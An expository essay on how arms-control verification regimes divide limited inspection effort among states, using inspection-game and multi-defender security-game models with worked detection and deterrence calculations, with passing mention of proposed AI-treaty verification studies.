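# How verification regimes divide monitoring effort among parties with different interests

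## What has to be divided, and among whom

A verification regime consists of the rules, people and equipment that the parties to an agreement use to check that all of them keep it. Most experience with such regimes comes from arms control. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties comply. Gathering information takes monitoring effort, such as inspector days, flights, sensor time or computation used for checking. No regime has enough of it to look everywhere all the time, so somebody must decide how much goes to each inspected party, meaning the state or company whose compliance is in question. The parties who pay for the effort and submit to it seldom want the same division.

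Suppose two rival states have agreed to limit a class of weapon. Each has declared 50 sites where such weapons could be built or stored, and a neutral agency can help verify compliance. The budget covers 20 inspections a year, so someone has to decide which 80 sites will go unvisited. Someone also has to decide what to do when an inspector finds a broken seal, or when a satellite image shows fresh concrete at an undeclared site. If the doubt persists, someone has to state formally that one of the states may have cheated.

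### Scanning, tracking and alarm

Scanning means searching a wide area or many sites for anything that deserves attention. Tracking means following one object, site or event after somebody has noticed it. An alarm is a formal statement that an event may be a violation, or a request that starts an inspection of it.

Regimes separate scanning from tracking largely because of cost. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that some methods are cheap to use at scale but often raise false alarms, while others are reliable but expensive. An efficient regime uses the cheap methods to find suspicious places and the expensive ones to check them, much as a laboratory tests pooled blood samples before testing individual patients.

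The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear facilities, for example, puts seals on containers and cameras in storage areas so that its inspectors need not remeasure everything at each visit. A sign of trouble from a seal or camera does not necessarily mean that anyone has removed material, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), so inspectors settle the question by verifying the material itself. A common response to an ambiguous finding is to take the plant's physical inventory again, which the agency itself has called time-consuming and costly, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a design study that started from the IAEA's framework. Each follow-up takes effort that could have gone into scanning elsewhere.

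Raising an alarm takes less effort than scanning or tracking, but it is politically harder. The IAEA may report a state to the United Nations Security Council merely because it cannot verify that the state complies. In practice, Baker finds, it appears to reserve such reports for cases with fairly plain evidence of a serious violation. States hesitate too. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that states do not formally demand an inspection when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron. They give no list of cases, so the claim is better read as an informed judgement than as a measured result, but it points to a real weakness, which is that a regime can scan and track well and still fail to raise an alarm.

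A verification regime also has to allocate the power to set priorities, which means deciding which sites come first and how much effort each receives. If one of the two rivals could write the agency's list of 20 sites, the inspectors could be impartial at every site and still spend the whole year in the other country. A treaty can fix the priorities by rule, leave them to the inspectors, or let states request individual inspections. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) count the choice between automatic and requested inspections among the features that affect how well a treaty can verify compliance.

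States can also influence priorities informally. Baker concludes from expert opinion and case studies that the IAEA learns of possible secret nuclear sites mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies. A state that chooses which tips to pass on therefore influences what the IAEA tracks, regardless of the treaty's terms.

### Who may hold these powers

Andersson Sundén and colleagues sort inspectors into three groups: the parties themselves, a body created by the treaty, and an existing body. Most commonly, the parties inspect each other. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched the trucks leave, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

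A treaty inspectorate is a permanent international staff that inspects on behalf of all parties. One example is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, which has about 100 inspectors. The parties can instead give the job to an existing agency. The IAEA was already about a decade old when the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required states without nuclear weapons to accept its inspections. It now carries out some 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. That is between two and three per facility, a much higher rate than 20 visits for 100 sites.

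Each state may also rely on national technical means, which are its own satellites, sensors and intelligence, used without the other side's invitation or help. The first Soviet-American agreements on nuclear arms, in 1972, relied on these alone because the Soviet Union rejected inspectors as potential spies. Only a few states have good capabilities of this kind. According to UNIDIR, one merit of an international organisation is that it offers data and techniques to parties that could not verify anything alone. UNIDIR also observes that technically advanced states tend to keep their own capacity even where such an organisation exists.

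These arrangements overlap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft AI treaty, comes close to the case of the two rivals. The United States and China would each run an independent verification effort, built on their intelligence services, alongside a joint technical body.

In such a setting, an agency mostly adds credibility. Baker tentatively suggests that sending the IAEA to a site that an intelligence service has already found may help because other governments may believe an international inspector where they would discount a rival's secret evidence. This is a reason for leaving the agency to raise the alarm even when states do most of the scanning, but it does not settle who should set the priorities.

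### What twenty inspections can find

Suppose now that two of the 100 declared sites hold forbidden weapons, and that the agency draws its 20 sites by lot. Let N be the number of sites, r the number in violation and n the number inspected. The chance of catching at least one violation is

P = 1 − C(N − r, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction gives the share of all possible inspection lists that contain none of the violating sites. With only two such sites the sum is short. The first escapes with probability 80/100; given that it has, the second escapes with probability 79/99. Both escape about 64% of the time, which leaves a detection probability of about 36%.

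Each additional inspection raises the probability of detection by less than the one before. Forty inspections would raise it to 64%, sixty to 84% and eighty to 96%. This relation between effort and detection probability is called the detection function, and its flattening matters whenever a regime must choose where to make one more visit. Detection is also more likely when there are more violating sites. With ten instead of two, the same 20 inspections would catch at least one about 90% of the time. The IAEA aims for 90 to 95% when it samples the most sensitive nuclear material in declared plants. To reach 90% against two violating sites, the agency in the example would need 69 inspections.

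Whether 36% is enough depends on what a violator stands to gain and lose. UNIDIR says that even a low level of verification can deter violations, because a violator cannot be sure of escaping detection. It proposes that verification should have a reasonable chance of finding a militarily significant violation in time to respond.

The formula overstates the chance of detection because it assumes that an inspector who visits a violating site will recognise the violation. *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality* explains that training for nuclear inspectors separates the probability of selecting the right item from the probability of identifying what is wrong with it. If inspectors in the example recognised a violation four times out of five, the 36% would fall to about 30%. The formula also assumes that the draw is secret. A state that knew the list in advance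 could move its weapons to the other eighty sites, and the detection probability would drop to zero.

The formula's most serious omission is sites outside the 100. Inspectors cannot find an undeclared factory by visiting declared sites, however often they go. In the early 1990s, Iraq came near to a nuclear weapon using secret facilities while IAEA inspectors were checking its declared ones. The formula leaves out any detection gained by spending money on scanning the rest of the country.

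### Missed violations and false alarms

*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) treats an inspection as a statistical test of the assumption that the inspected party has behaved legally. The inspectorate raises an alarm if it rejects that assumption. It can err by rejecting the assumption when the party has complied, which is a false alarm, or by accepting it when the party has cheated, which is a missed violation.

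With a fixed amount of evidence, an inspectorate usually has to trade false alarms against missed violations. Suppose each visit to an innocent site has a 5% chance of turning up something that looks like cheating. An agency that made 20 such visits a year would have a 64% chance each year of finding grounds to suspect at least one state that had done nothing wrong. It could require stronger evidence before reporting a violation, but it would then miss more real ones. It could also send inspectors back for a second look, but that would leave fewer visits for other sites.

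False alarms tend to hurt both the accused state and the inspectorate. The state faces an unjust charge and a disruptive investigation, while the inspectorate wastes effort and loses some of the trust it will need when it next raises an alarm. Two rival states may still weigh false alarms and missed violations very differently. A state that fears a surprise attack will tolerate many false alarms about its enemy to avoid missing one violation, but it will take the opposite view of alarms about itself.

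Clear evidence is a less reliable sign of a good verification regime than it seems. In the 1980s, American officials wanted verification to give clear answers about Soviet compliance. In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, O'Neill (1991) used a simple model to argue that a system with more ambiguous results may deter violations better and cause fewer false alarms. One possible reason is that when deterrence works, there are few flagrant violations to find, so most of the evidence inspectors collect is ambiguous.

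### What the parties want

Each rival would prefer that all 20 inspections take place on the other's territory. That would give inspectors a 64% chance of finding at least one of two violating sites among the other's fifty, and no chance of finding any among its own. Ten inspections each would make the chance 36% on both sides. UNIDIR describes the usual settlement as a rule of reciprocity, since every party wants as much access to the others as possible but learns that it will get only as much as it accepts at home.

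Hosts, however, also have reason to limit inspections to protect their secrets. During the negotiations on nuclear safeguards, Japan pressed for especially strict rules against disclosure by inspectors, and Baker suggests that technical leaders in an industry worried most about losing their know-how. Regimes use managed access to address such fears, under which a host may, for instance, cover equipment unrelated to the treaty. Dividing up inspections remains difficult because the sensitive sites that a host most wants to keep visitors away from can also be good places to hide violations.

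The parties also have to divide the financial contributions and the interruptions to work that verification requires. Developing countries feared that new IAEA measures would reduce the agency's technical assistance to them. Major producers of uranium and thorium opposed safeguards on mining and ore processing, where they would have carried the burden.

Treating states equally can mean giving each the same number of inspections or the same risk of being caught. If the first state has 70 of the 100 sites and the second has 30, ten inspections each would give a 27% chance of finding at least one of two violating sites in the first state and a 56% chance in the second. Fourteen inspections in the first and six in the second would bring both chances to about 36%, but the first state would receive more than twice as many inspections. Treaties have often set uniform rules even though this wastes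 effort. UNIDIR notes that the IAEA spends enormous resources on verifying states of which only a tiny minority might ever cheat, because a regime that ranked its members by suspicion would have been much harder to agree on.

Baker's full list of pressures on negotiators also includes national sovereignty, privacy rights, reluctance to pass new laws, and the wishes of particular senators. For example, senators' wishes influenced New START, the 2010 Russian-American treaty, which provided for an exchange of missile-test data that the chief American negotiator thought was no longer needed for verification. Baker pieced the list together from negotiating histories, outcomes and the parties' incentives, and warns that much of the bargaining was never publicly recorded.

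### How anyone can know what works

Mathematical models are the oldest approach to this problem. An inspection game models an inspector with limited resources facing a party that may gain by cheating and plans accordingly. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, trace such work back to 1961 and the problem of a nuclear test ban. A model can show which division of effort is best if its assumptions hold. An agency can estimate technical inputs such as detection probabilities. But to predict whether a state will be deterred, the model also needs a figure for how much that state values cheating and fears exposure, which nobody can measure with confidence.

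Laboratory experiments replace the idealised players with real people. The experimenter knows who cheated, which no treaty inspectorate does, and can change one rule at a time. But volunteers playing for small sums are very different from defence ministries.

The records of operating regimes show what governments accepted and where inspectors went, but are much weaker on what inspectors missed. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, but he concedes that a secret kept well enough would not appear in the record. He expects few such secrets, since states gain prestige and deterrence from revealing a bomb and new governments sometimes expose old programmes, though Israel and South Africa were slow to announce theirs. Andersson Sundén and colleagues use data on the treaty provisions for 99 verification mechanisms from 1959 to 2015. These data describe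 what the treaties allow, which may differ from what inspectors did. The record is also ageing. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), the Uppsala research centre that compiles these data, counts no new agreement with independent verification in the 2000s.

For technologies that no treaty yet covers, only design studies exist. They can show that a scheme is coherent, estimate its costs and identify its gaps. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concede that many ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, and propose physical access to data centres as a substitute. A technical design cannot determine whether rival states would grant that access, which is a political question.

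## One inspector and many inspected parties: what the models say

Inspection games combine the probability of detection, such as the 36% chance given by twenty visits among 100 sites, with what a violator could gain or lose.

*Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) gives a small example. A party decides whether to violate a rule, an inspector decides whether to inspect, and neither sees the other's choice before making its own. The payoffs below measure how good or bad each outcome is for each side.

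| | Inspector inspects | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Party violates | party −1, inspector 1 | party 2, inspector −2 |
| Party complies | party 0, inspector −1 | party 0, inspector 0 |

If the inspector always came, the party would comply. But the inspector would then lose 1 on each visit and find nothing, so it would do better to stay away. The party could then gain 2 by violating, which would bring the inspector back. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because one side would always do better by changing.

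The two sides can reach a stable outcome only if both randomise. Let q be the probability of an inspection. Violating gives the party an average payoff of −q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − 3q, and complying gives it 0, so the party is indifferent when q = 2/3. Let p be the probability of a violation. Inspecting gives the inspector an average payoff of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and not inspecting gives −2p, so the inspector is indifferent when p = 1/4. If the inspector inspects two times in three and the party violates one time in four, neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

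Each side's probability depends on the other side's payoffs rather than its own. If the penalty for a caught violator rose from 1 to 4, the inspector could cut its visits to one time in three, and the party would still violate one time in four. Tsebelis, who first applied inspection games to criminal justice, concluded that heavier penalties change how often the authorities enforce the law but not how often people commit crimes. That result does not hold in the more general version that Kolokoltsov and colleagues set out, where the inspector collects the fine, so a heavier fine makes inspection more attractive and violations become rarer.

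### When cheating stops paying

A treaty inspectorate has different aims from an inspector who profits from every catch. For the inspectorate in Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, the best outcome is that the state complies. A detected violation is a loss, and an undetected one is a larger loss. The state gets 0 if it complies, gains d from an undetected violation and loses b from a detected one. If P is the detection probability, a violation brings the state on average

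d(1 − P) − bP

and this falls to zero once

P = d / (b + d).

Above that threshold, a state expects to lose more than it gains by cheating, so it complies. This is the deterrence condition. The threshold is 50% if the gain and the loss are equal, 75% if the gain is three times the loss, and 10% if the loss is nine times the gain. The 36% chance of detection in the earlier example would deter a state only if it stood to lose at least about 1.8 times as much from detection as it could gain by cheating in secret.

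Heavy punishment can make up for limited inspection, but an inspectorate usually controls only the inspections. Punishment depends on governments, which may hesitate to raise an alarm. Suppose they raised one in only half of the cases that inspectors found, and the violator kept its gain in the other half. The 36% would fall to 18%, and the punishment would have to be about four and a half times the gain.

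False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a state that can be harmed by one even when it complies has less to lose by cheating. If a complying state faces a false alarm with probability α and loses f when it happens, then under Avenhaus's payoffs the detection probability needed to deter cheating rises to (d + fα)/(b + d). With b and d both at 10, f at 5 and a false alarm one year in five, this threshold rises from 50% to 55%.

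They also bring back the endless cycle of the small game. Verifying a state that always complies yields only false alarms, so the inspectorate would be tempted to stop, and the state would then be tempted to cheat. Avenhaus's remedy is "inspector leadership", in which the inspectorate commits to verifying and credibly announces how sensitive its test will be. A sensitive enough test makes the state comply, even though the state knows the rule in advance. In their survey *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) argue that such commitment applies naturally to inspections, and a treaty is an obvious way to make it. The inspectorate can publish the odds of a visit and still keep the list of sites secret.

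### Two parties and one budget

An inspectorate with more than one party to inspect must decide how to divide its effort. Few modellers have studied this problem. Kilgour and Avenhaus (1994) made an early attempt in *The optimal distribution of IAEA inspection effort*, written for Canada's foreign ministry. According to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015), the inspector in their 1994 model could only choose whether to inspect. In *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004) let the inspector divide a fixed budget in any proportion between two parties. They found that the best division depends on the shape of the detection function.

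Take a budget of 2 units and two parties with the same payoffs. Suppose first that effort has diminishing returns, with

P(x) = 1 − exp(−x)

where x is the effort spent on a party. The first unit adds 63 percentage points and the second only 23. An even split gives each party a detection probability of 63%. The inspectorate could instead toss a coin and spend everything on one party, which would then face 86% while the other faced nothing. Since neither party knows how the coin fell, each has to reckon with the average, 43%.

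Now suppose that effort has increasing returns, with

P(x) = (x/2)²

so that the first unit adds 25 points and the second 75. An even split gives each party 25%. The coin toss gives one party 100% and the other nothing, for an average of 50%.

Avenhaus and Kilgour prove the general rule behind these numbers. With diminishing returns, the inspector should spread effort over the parties in fixed amounts. With increasing returns, it should concentrate on one party chosen at random. This choice can decide whether deterrence works. If gain and loss are equal, the threshold is 50%. With diminishing returns, the even split then deters both parties and the coin toss deters neither. A bigger budget would not change the coin toss result, because a party that escapes inspection half the time can never face more than a 50% chance of detection. With increasing returns, the coin toss just reaches the threshold,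 and an even split would need 2.8 units to do the same.

Random sampling of sites has diminishing returns, as the formula for the 100 sites showed. Increasing returns are more likely where a small effort finds almost nothing. For example, if a team can watch a factory for only one shift in three, and the operators know which one, they can do forbidden work during the other two.

Concentration also works only as long as the parties cannot tell where the inspectors went. A state that sees them arrive next door knows that it is safe from inspection for the rest of the year. Avenhaus shows the effect of such knowledge in a problem about when to make a single extra inspection at one plant. The inspector's best plan is a fixed date if the operator can observe the inspection and a random date if not, and the operator gains less from cheating in the second case.

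### What equal shares cost

A treaty may fix the division of inspection effort in advance, for instance by requiring the same amount for every party. Avenhaus and Kilgour conclude that such constraints can cause significant inefficiencies. Equal shares cut the detection probability from 50% to 25% when returns to effort are increasing, but they do not reduce it when returns are diminishing and the parties are identical, because the best division is then equal anyway.

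Equal shares can fail when parties differ in how much they stand to gain. With the same diminishing returns and budget of 2, suppose the first party would gain three times what it risks, and the second only a third. Their deterrence thresholds are then 75% and 25%. Equal shares give each a 63% chance of detection, which is too low to deter the first and far more than the second requires. The first party needs 1.39 units and the second 0.29, so an unequal division can deter both with 1.67 units, which is within the budget. An inspectorate bound to equal shares would need 1.39 units for each party, about two-thirds more in total.

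The same reasoning works for any number of states. Each state requires a certain amount of inspection effort to bring its detection probability up to its own threshold, and an inspectorate can deter them all if its available effort covers the sum of these amounts. Avenhaus and Canty (2011), in *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources*, apply game theory with many players to routine inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and also start from the conditions for deterring each state.

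Uniform standards can also take a lot of extra effort for purely technical reasons. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), a design study, designs a fleet of inspection craft to check satellites for nuclear warheads. Some satellites are so hard to inspect this way that 0.8% of the targets take up 16% of the effort. Checking those 67 satellites by other methods would save 11 inspection craft. The other methods would have to be real checks, because satellites that nobody checked would be the obvious place for a warhead. As *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out, a rational violator picks the route where it is least likely to be caught, so a regime as a whole is roughly as good as its weakest part.

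Equal treatment may still be justified, because the calculation assumes that every state stays in the treaty, including the one whose threshold the inspectorate has put at 75%. If unequal shares drove that state out, the saving would be worthless.

### Many sites, and limits on each

Real inspectorates divide effort first among countries and then among the facilities within each country. Hohzaki (2007), in *An inspection game with multiple inspectees*, extends Avenhaus and Kilgour's model to any number of countries and solves these two problems in reverse order. For each possible share of the budget a country could receive, he finds the assignment of staff to facilities that is least likely to miss a violation, allowing for differences in inspection cost. The results give the country's detection function. He then uses these functions to divide the budget among the countries. In the equilibrium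 he finds, the inspector uses a fixed division while the countries randomise between complying and violating.

Host countries often restrict what inspectors may do at particular sites. *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds* (Deutsch, Golany and colleagues, 2013) therefore limits both the inspector's total effort and the effort at each site. In its main example, one party owns seven sites and can commit at most one violation, which would gain it 30, 25, 20, 18, 12, 10 or 7, depending on the site. Each unit of inspection effort at a site reduces the gain there by 1.

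The inspector begins with the most tempting site. The first 5 units bring its value down to 25, level with the second site. The next 10 units bring both down to 20, level with the third, and so on. At 122 units, the sum of the seven gains, the party has nothing to gain from a violation at any site, so it complies.

Deutsch and colleagues then lower two of the ceilings, so that the inspector may spend at most 8 units on the fourth site and 7 on the fifth. The party can now always gain 10 at the fourth site, so no budget deters the violation, and budget beyond 55 units has no effect. A ceiling that limits inspection of one sensitive plant can therefore prevent deterrence however thoroughly the inspector checks the others. Minimum amounts, which their model leaves out, would be less harmful here. Guaranteeing every site at least 10 units would raise the total from 122 to 125, because only the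 last site needs fewer than 10. Deutsch (2021), in *A polynomial-time method to compute all Nash equilibria solutions*, later solved a more general game with restrictions on the effort at each site.

In the seven-site example, a larger budget can even leave the inspector worse off. When the budget is just below 5 units, the party would certainly violate at the first site, where the inspector puts all its effort. Just above 5, the party violates at the second site a third of the time, and the inspector's payoff drops by a third. The payoff does not recover until the budget reaches 7.5. However, this payoff leaves out the basic harm that a violation does at each site, so if the first site were much more dangerous than the others, the shift away from it could still be an improvement. The violator's expected gain falls steadily as the budget grows, so the extra money never weakens deterrence.

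All these models treat effort as uniform, like inspector days. McCann and Dahan (2025), in *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources*, instead study an inspector with different kinds of resources, such as scanners and sniffer dogs, and a smuggler with goods of unequal value. Each side knows its own resources but only the probabilities of what the other has. One of their examples has five hiding places and four inspection units, with detection rates of 90%, 80%, 80% and 55%. The inspector's best strategy is to rotate the three best units among the three roomiest places, so that each place has an average detection rate of 83%, and put the weakest unit on the fourth. The fifth place holds only one item and gets no inspection, although the smuggler hides one of the most valuable items there.

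In this game neither side's best plan depends on the exact detection rates, so the inspector gains nothing by hiding how good its equipment is, but it does gain from knowing more about the smuggler. McCann and Dahan estimate from port and seizure data that better information about drug shipments would let inspectors in California seize up to $20 million more a year. The smuggler in their model always smuggles, but a state can decide to comply, and an inspectorate that wants to deter a state from cheating has a reason to show it how good the equipment is.

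### Guessed payoffs and the modellers' reply

The payoffs and detection functions put into the models can be guesses, but even a model with known payoffs can make a poor prediction. Avenhaus tests one on Munich's public transport, where the payoffs are ordinary sums of money. If passengers weigh the fare against the fine, then under the model, inspectors should check a share of them equal to the fare divided by the fine, and Munich's actual figures roughly fitted. The model also predicts that fines will exactly pay for the inspectors, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they brought in only about half the cost. Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare dodgers recognise the inspectors in time, and that passengers vary more in their habits than the model allows.

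Results can vary much more when the payoffs are assumed. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds a deterrence condition into a model of two powers that agree to pause AI development. Under one set of assumptions, the agreement remains worth keeping for 18.9 months. Halving the assumed cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules the agreement out from the first day. Gan calls the calibration illustrative, and the wide spread in results is a good reason to treat it that way.

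The modellers' best reply is that some conclusions need very little information. The deterrence condition depends only on the ratio of d to b, and an inspectorate need not know that ratio exactly. A detection probability of 63% deters every party whose gain is less than about 1.7 times its loss, so a rough estimate is enough unless it falls near that threshold. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes a game that requires even less information, in which an inspector spreads a fixed number of visits over a longer series of periods and the violator can count them. The inspector's best strategy in that game does not depend on how many violations the other side intends or what it would gain from them. This is a strong answer to the question of when to visit one party, but it does not help an inspectorate choose between two parties with different temptations.

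Detection functions are easier to estimate, since inspectors can test equipment and procedures. *Sensor Scheduling in Intrusion Detection Games with Uncertain Payoffs* (2025) models a defender who starts without accurate detection probabilities and learns them from sensor feedback during the game. This approach suits a fence that intruders test often, but a treaty inspectorate may go decades without a confirmed violation and gets no feedback from violations it misses.

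The shape of the function matters more than its exact values. Suppose an inspectorate with a budget of 2, as in the example, did not know which case it faced. An even split would give it 63% in the first case and 25% in the second, while the coin toss would give it 43% and 50%. The coin toss would be safer, but hardly any treaty would accept it. Most of the models also treat the inspected parties as independent of each other, but two rivals are not, because a state that suspects the other of cheating has more reason to cheat itself.

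Officials and political scientists have also complained that modellers treat states that have ratified a treaty as likely cheats. Avenhaus answers that modellers can show compliance is a state's best choice only by working out what would happen if it cheated. This is a fair answer, and it fits his view that the arms-control model offers insight into the problem, while the ticket model gives concrete advice. The advice to randomise, to commit in advance and to avoid low ceilings at tempting sites does not depend on precise payoffs.

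Dividing effort among named states requires someone to estimate how tempted each state is to cheat, and every state has an interest in a low estimate for itself and a high one for its rival. Avenhaus and Canty chose a formal, quantified method because the Non-Proliferation Treaty originally stressed objectivity, but a formula treats states alike only once these estimates are entered.

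## Several monitors with different interests: what the models say

An inspectorate with a single budget can avoid sending two teams to the same site by accident. Many agreements have several monitors (states or organisations that watch for violations), and each makes its own plans. Suppose one of 100 sites is in violation and two monitors can each visit 20. With a shared plan, they visit 40 different sites and have a 40% chance of finding the violation. If each independently picks its 20 sites at random, the chance that both miss it is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so the chance of finding it falls to 36%. On average, their choices overlap at four sites.

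The gap between a shared plan and separate draws widens with more monitors. Five monitors with 20 visits each could cover all 100 sites under a shared plan, but with separate draws they would miss the violation about a third of the time. Two monitors can close the gap without showing each other their lists if one draws its 20 sites from the first fifty and the other from the second fifty, which again gives a 40% chance of finding the violation.

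### What monitors lose by planning apart

A simple division of territory does not always work. *Defender (Mis)coordination in Security Games* (Jiang, Procaccia and colleagues, 2013) studies how much is lost when defenders plan separately instead of together. The defenders protect a set of targets, and an attacker who knows how often they guard each one picks the best one to attack. In monitoring, the defenders are the monitors and the attacker is a violator choosing a site. The paper assumes that all the defenders want the same thing. If the sites are equally valuable, a shared plan is at most about 1.58 times as good as the best separate plans.

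With unequal sites, the loss has no upper limit. For example, suppose there are three sites in a row and two monitors, each of which can reach the middle site and the one at its own end. The middle site is so dangerous that someone must always watch it. Monitors that coordinate can take turns there while the other watches its own end, so each end is watched half the time. Without coordination, one monitor has to stay in the middle permanently, and the violator can safely use that monitor's end, which the other monitor can't reach.

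The loss can also be large among equal sites if each monitor plans without considering what later monitors will do. Suppose two regions have nine sites each, and a monitor can watch either all nine sites in its own region at once or a single site in the other. A monitor that plans alone and wants to leave no site unwatched spreads its time evenly over these ten options, so it watches each site 10% of the time. The other monitor then does the same, and no site is watched more than 20% of the time. If each monitor had watched only its own region, every site would have been watched 100% of the time.

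Jiang and colleagues also simulated two patrol boats in Boston's port, with randomly drawn values for the targets. Compared with a shared plan, the best separate patrols lost at most 4% when the targets had similar values, and up to 30% when some were much more attractive to the attacker. When the boats planned one after the other in the worse order, the losses reached 43% in the first case and 70% in the second. The values are assumed, but the pattern suggests that coordination matters most where several monitors can reach the same few important sites.

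### Who does the watching

Monitors with the same goal may still disagree about who should contribute. Detection is a public good because every party benefits when a violation is discovered, whether or not that party helped find it. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out that the amount of a public good can depend on the sum of everyone's contributions, on the largest contribution alone ("best shot"), or on the smallest ("weakest link"). In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian (2004) worked out who contributes in each case when the good is a system's reliability.

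In his model, each party adds effort until another unit would cost it more than it gains. With the detection function from the previous section, P(x) = 1 − exp(−x), a party that values detection at v and has a cost of c per unit of effort stops when P = 1 − c/v. If Monitor A values detection at 10 times the cost of a unit of effort and Monitor B at 4 times, A acting alone would stop at a 90% chance of detection and B at 75%.

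| What decides detection | Who works | Detection probability | Best joint plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | A alone | 90% | 93% |
| Largest effort | A alone, or B alone | 90% or 75% | 93% |
| Smallest effort | both, at most up to B's limit | at most 75% | 86% |

When both monitors look independently at the same site, detection depends on the sum of their efforts, because with this function their chances of missing multiply to exp(−(x₁ + x₂)). A then does all the monitoring and B free-rides. A doesn't take B's benefit into account, so detection stays slightly below the joint optimum.

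Sometimes detection depends only on the largest effort (the "best shot"), as when one sharp satellite image makes all the blurred ones useless. Varian treats this case as equivalent to the one where efforts add up, but he gives no proof, and this example has a second equilibrium, in which B does the work. A then gets 10 × 0.75 = 7.5 without any effort. Taking over would require 2.3 units of effort from A and leave it with only 6.7, so A stays idle and detection remains at 75%. This is consistent with Hirshleifer's finding that best-shot goods suffer more from underprovision than ordinary ones.

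The smallest effort determines the outcome when each monitor covers its own region and the violator uses whichever region is watched less closely. Effort beyond the other monitor's level is then wasted, so the less interested monitor sets the level for both. Monitors are less tempted to free ride because a monitor that cuts its effort also cuts its own protection. If the monitors are identical, there need not be a shortfall, which helps explain why Hirshleifer finds underprovision milder in this case. The table shows a shortfall because A and B are unequal.

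Adding monitors may not help either. If detection depends on the sum of the monitors' efforts, ten identical monitors that each value detection as much as B does will still stop at a total of 75%, although their joint interest would justify 97.5%.

The order in which the parties commit to their budgets also matters. If A commits first, it can choose to spend nothing, and B will then provide 75%. If B commits first, it can do the same, and A will provide 90%. Varian concludes that the party with less to gain should commit first. For weakest-link cases, he suggests a standard of due care, with liability for anyone who falls below it. A treaty could set such a minimum for inspections, but it would be hard to enforce on intelligence services, whose effort is secret.

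### Monitors with different fears

Monitors may also differ over which violation worries them most. *Stackelberg Security Games with Multiple Uncoordinated Defenders* (Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge, 2018) models this case. Every defender can protect any target and wants all of them to be safe, but the defenders differ over which targets matter most. They choose independently and at the same time. The attacker then picks one target, knowing how likely each is to be protected but not where the defenders will be on the day. It always attacks somewhere, so the model fits a state that has already decided to cheat better than one that inspections might still deter.

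Suppose a country is monitored by two neighbours, one to its north and one to its south. It has three possible missile sites, all equally useful to it. Missiles at the north site would mainly threaten the northern neighbour, and missiles at the south site would mainly threaten the southern one. Missiles at the middle site would pose a smaller threat to both. Each neighbour can watch one site at a time.

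The northern neighbour will not watch the south site, since that would only push the violator towards sites that it fears more. It divides its time between the north and the middle, and the southern neighbour divides its own between the south and the middle. If each watches its own site with probability p, both are away from the middle site with probability p², so the middle site gets 1 − p². The violator looks for the weakest spot, so the neighbours even out the three probabilities:

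p = 1 − p²

which gives p = 61.8%. A shared plan could rotate the two monitors over the three sites and give each site 66.7%. Jiang and colleagues obtain the same two figures for defenders with a common goal who cannot reach the far site. Here the neighbours can reach it but have no wish to protect it.

Strictly speaking, 61.8% is not an equilibrium. When all three sites are equal, each neighbour risks a violation at the site nearest to it. Either neighbour can prevent this by moving a little of its time from the middle site to its own, so that the violator chooses the middle site instead. Moving even less time would also work and would leave the middle site better monitored, so there is no best amount to move. Gan and colleagues show that an exact equilibrium may not exist for this reason, but that the defenders can always get as close to one as they like.

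According to *Multi-defender Security Games with Schedules* (2023), fixed patrol routes can leave the game with no equilibrium, but allowing a patrol to skip any stop on its route avoids this problem.

*Equilibrium Analysis of Multi-Defender Security Games* (Lou and Vorobeychik, 2015) finds that defenders who protect only their own targets often protect them too much, sometimes by a wide margin. A likely reason is that each extra guard helps send the attacker to somebody else's targets. Monitors can therefore be expected to do too much where each watches its own sites, but to free ride and do too little where they watch the same sites for the same reasons.

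### Exaggerated threats

A coordinator could give the two neighbours their 66.7%, but it would have to know what they fear. In *Mechanism Design for Defense Coordination in Security Games*, Gan, Elkind and colleagues (2020) consider a coordinator that pools the defenders' resources and asks each defender how much it values every target. To persuade them to join, the coordinator promises each defender at least as much as that defender would get in the worst equilibrium without coordination. They prove that with three or more targets, no rule can both keep this promise and ensure that honest reporting is always a defender's best choice.

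To see why, suppose the middle site now holds long-range missiles, so both neighbours fear it most. Each neighbour fears the site nearest to it second and the far site least. Two monitors cannot watch three sites all the time, so any plan leaves the violator a best place to cheat. Suppose that under the coordinator's plan this is the north site.

The northern neighbour can claim to fear the north site even more than the middle one. Acting alone, it could have watched the north site all the time, so the coordinator cannot keep its promise and still leave the violation there. The southern neighbour could have watched the middle site all the time, which rules that site out too. That leaves only the south site for the violation, so the northern neighbour has gained by exaggerating the threat to itself. If the original plan had favoured the north, the southern neighbour could have gained in the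 same way.

If both monitors exaggerate, the coordinator has to rule out both the north and the south. The violation then happens at the middle site, which both monitors fear most.

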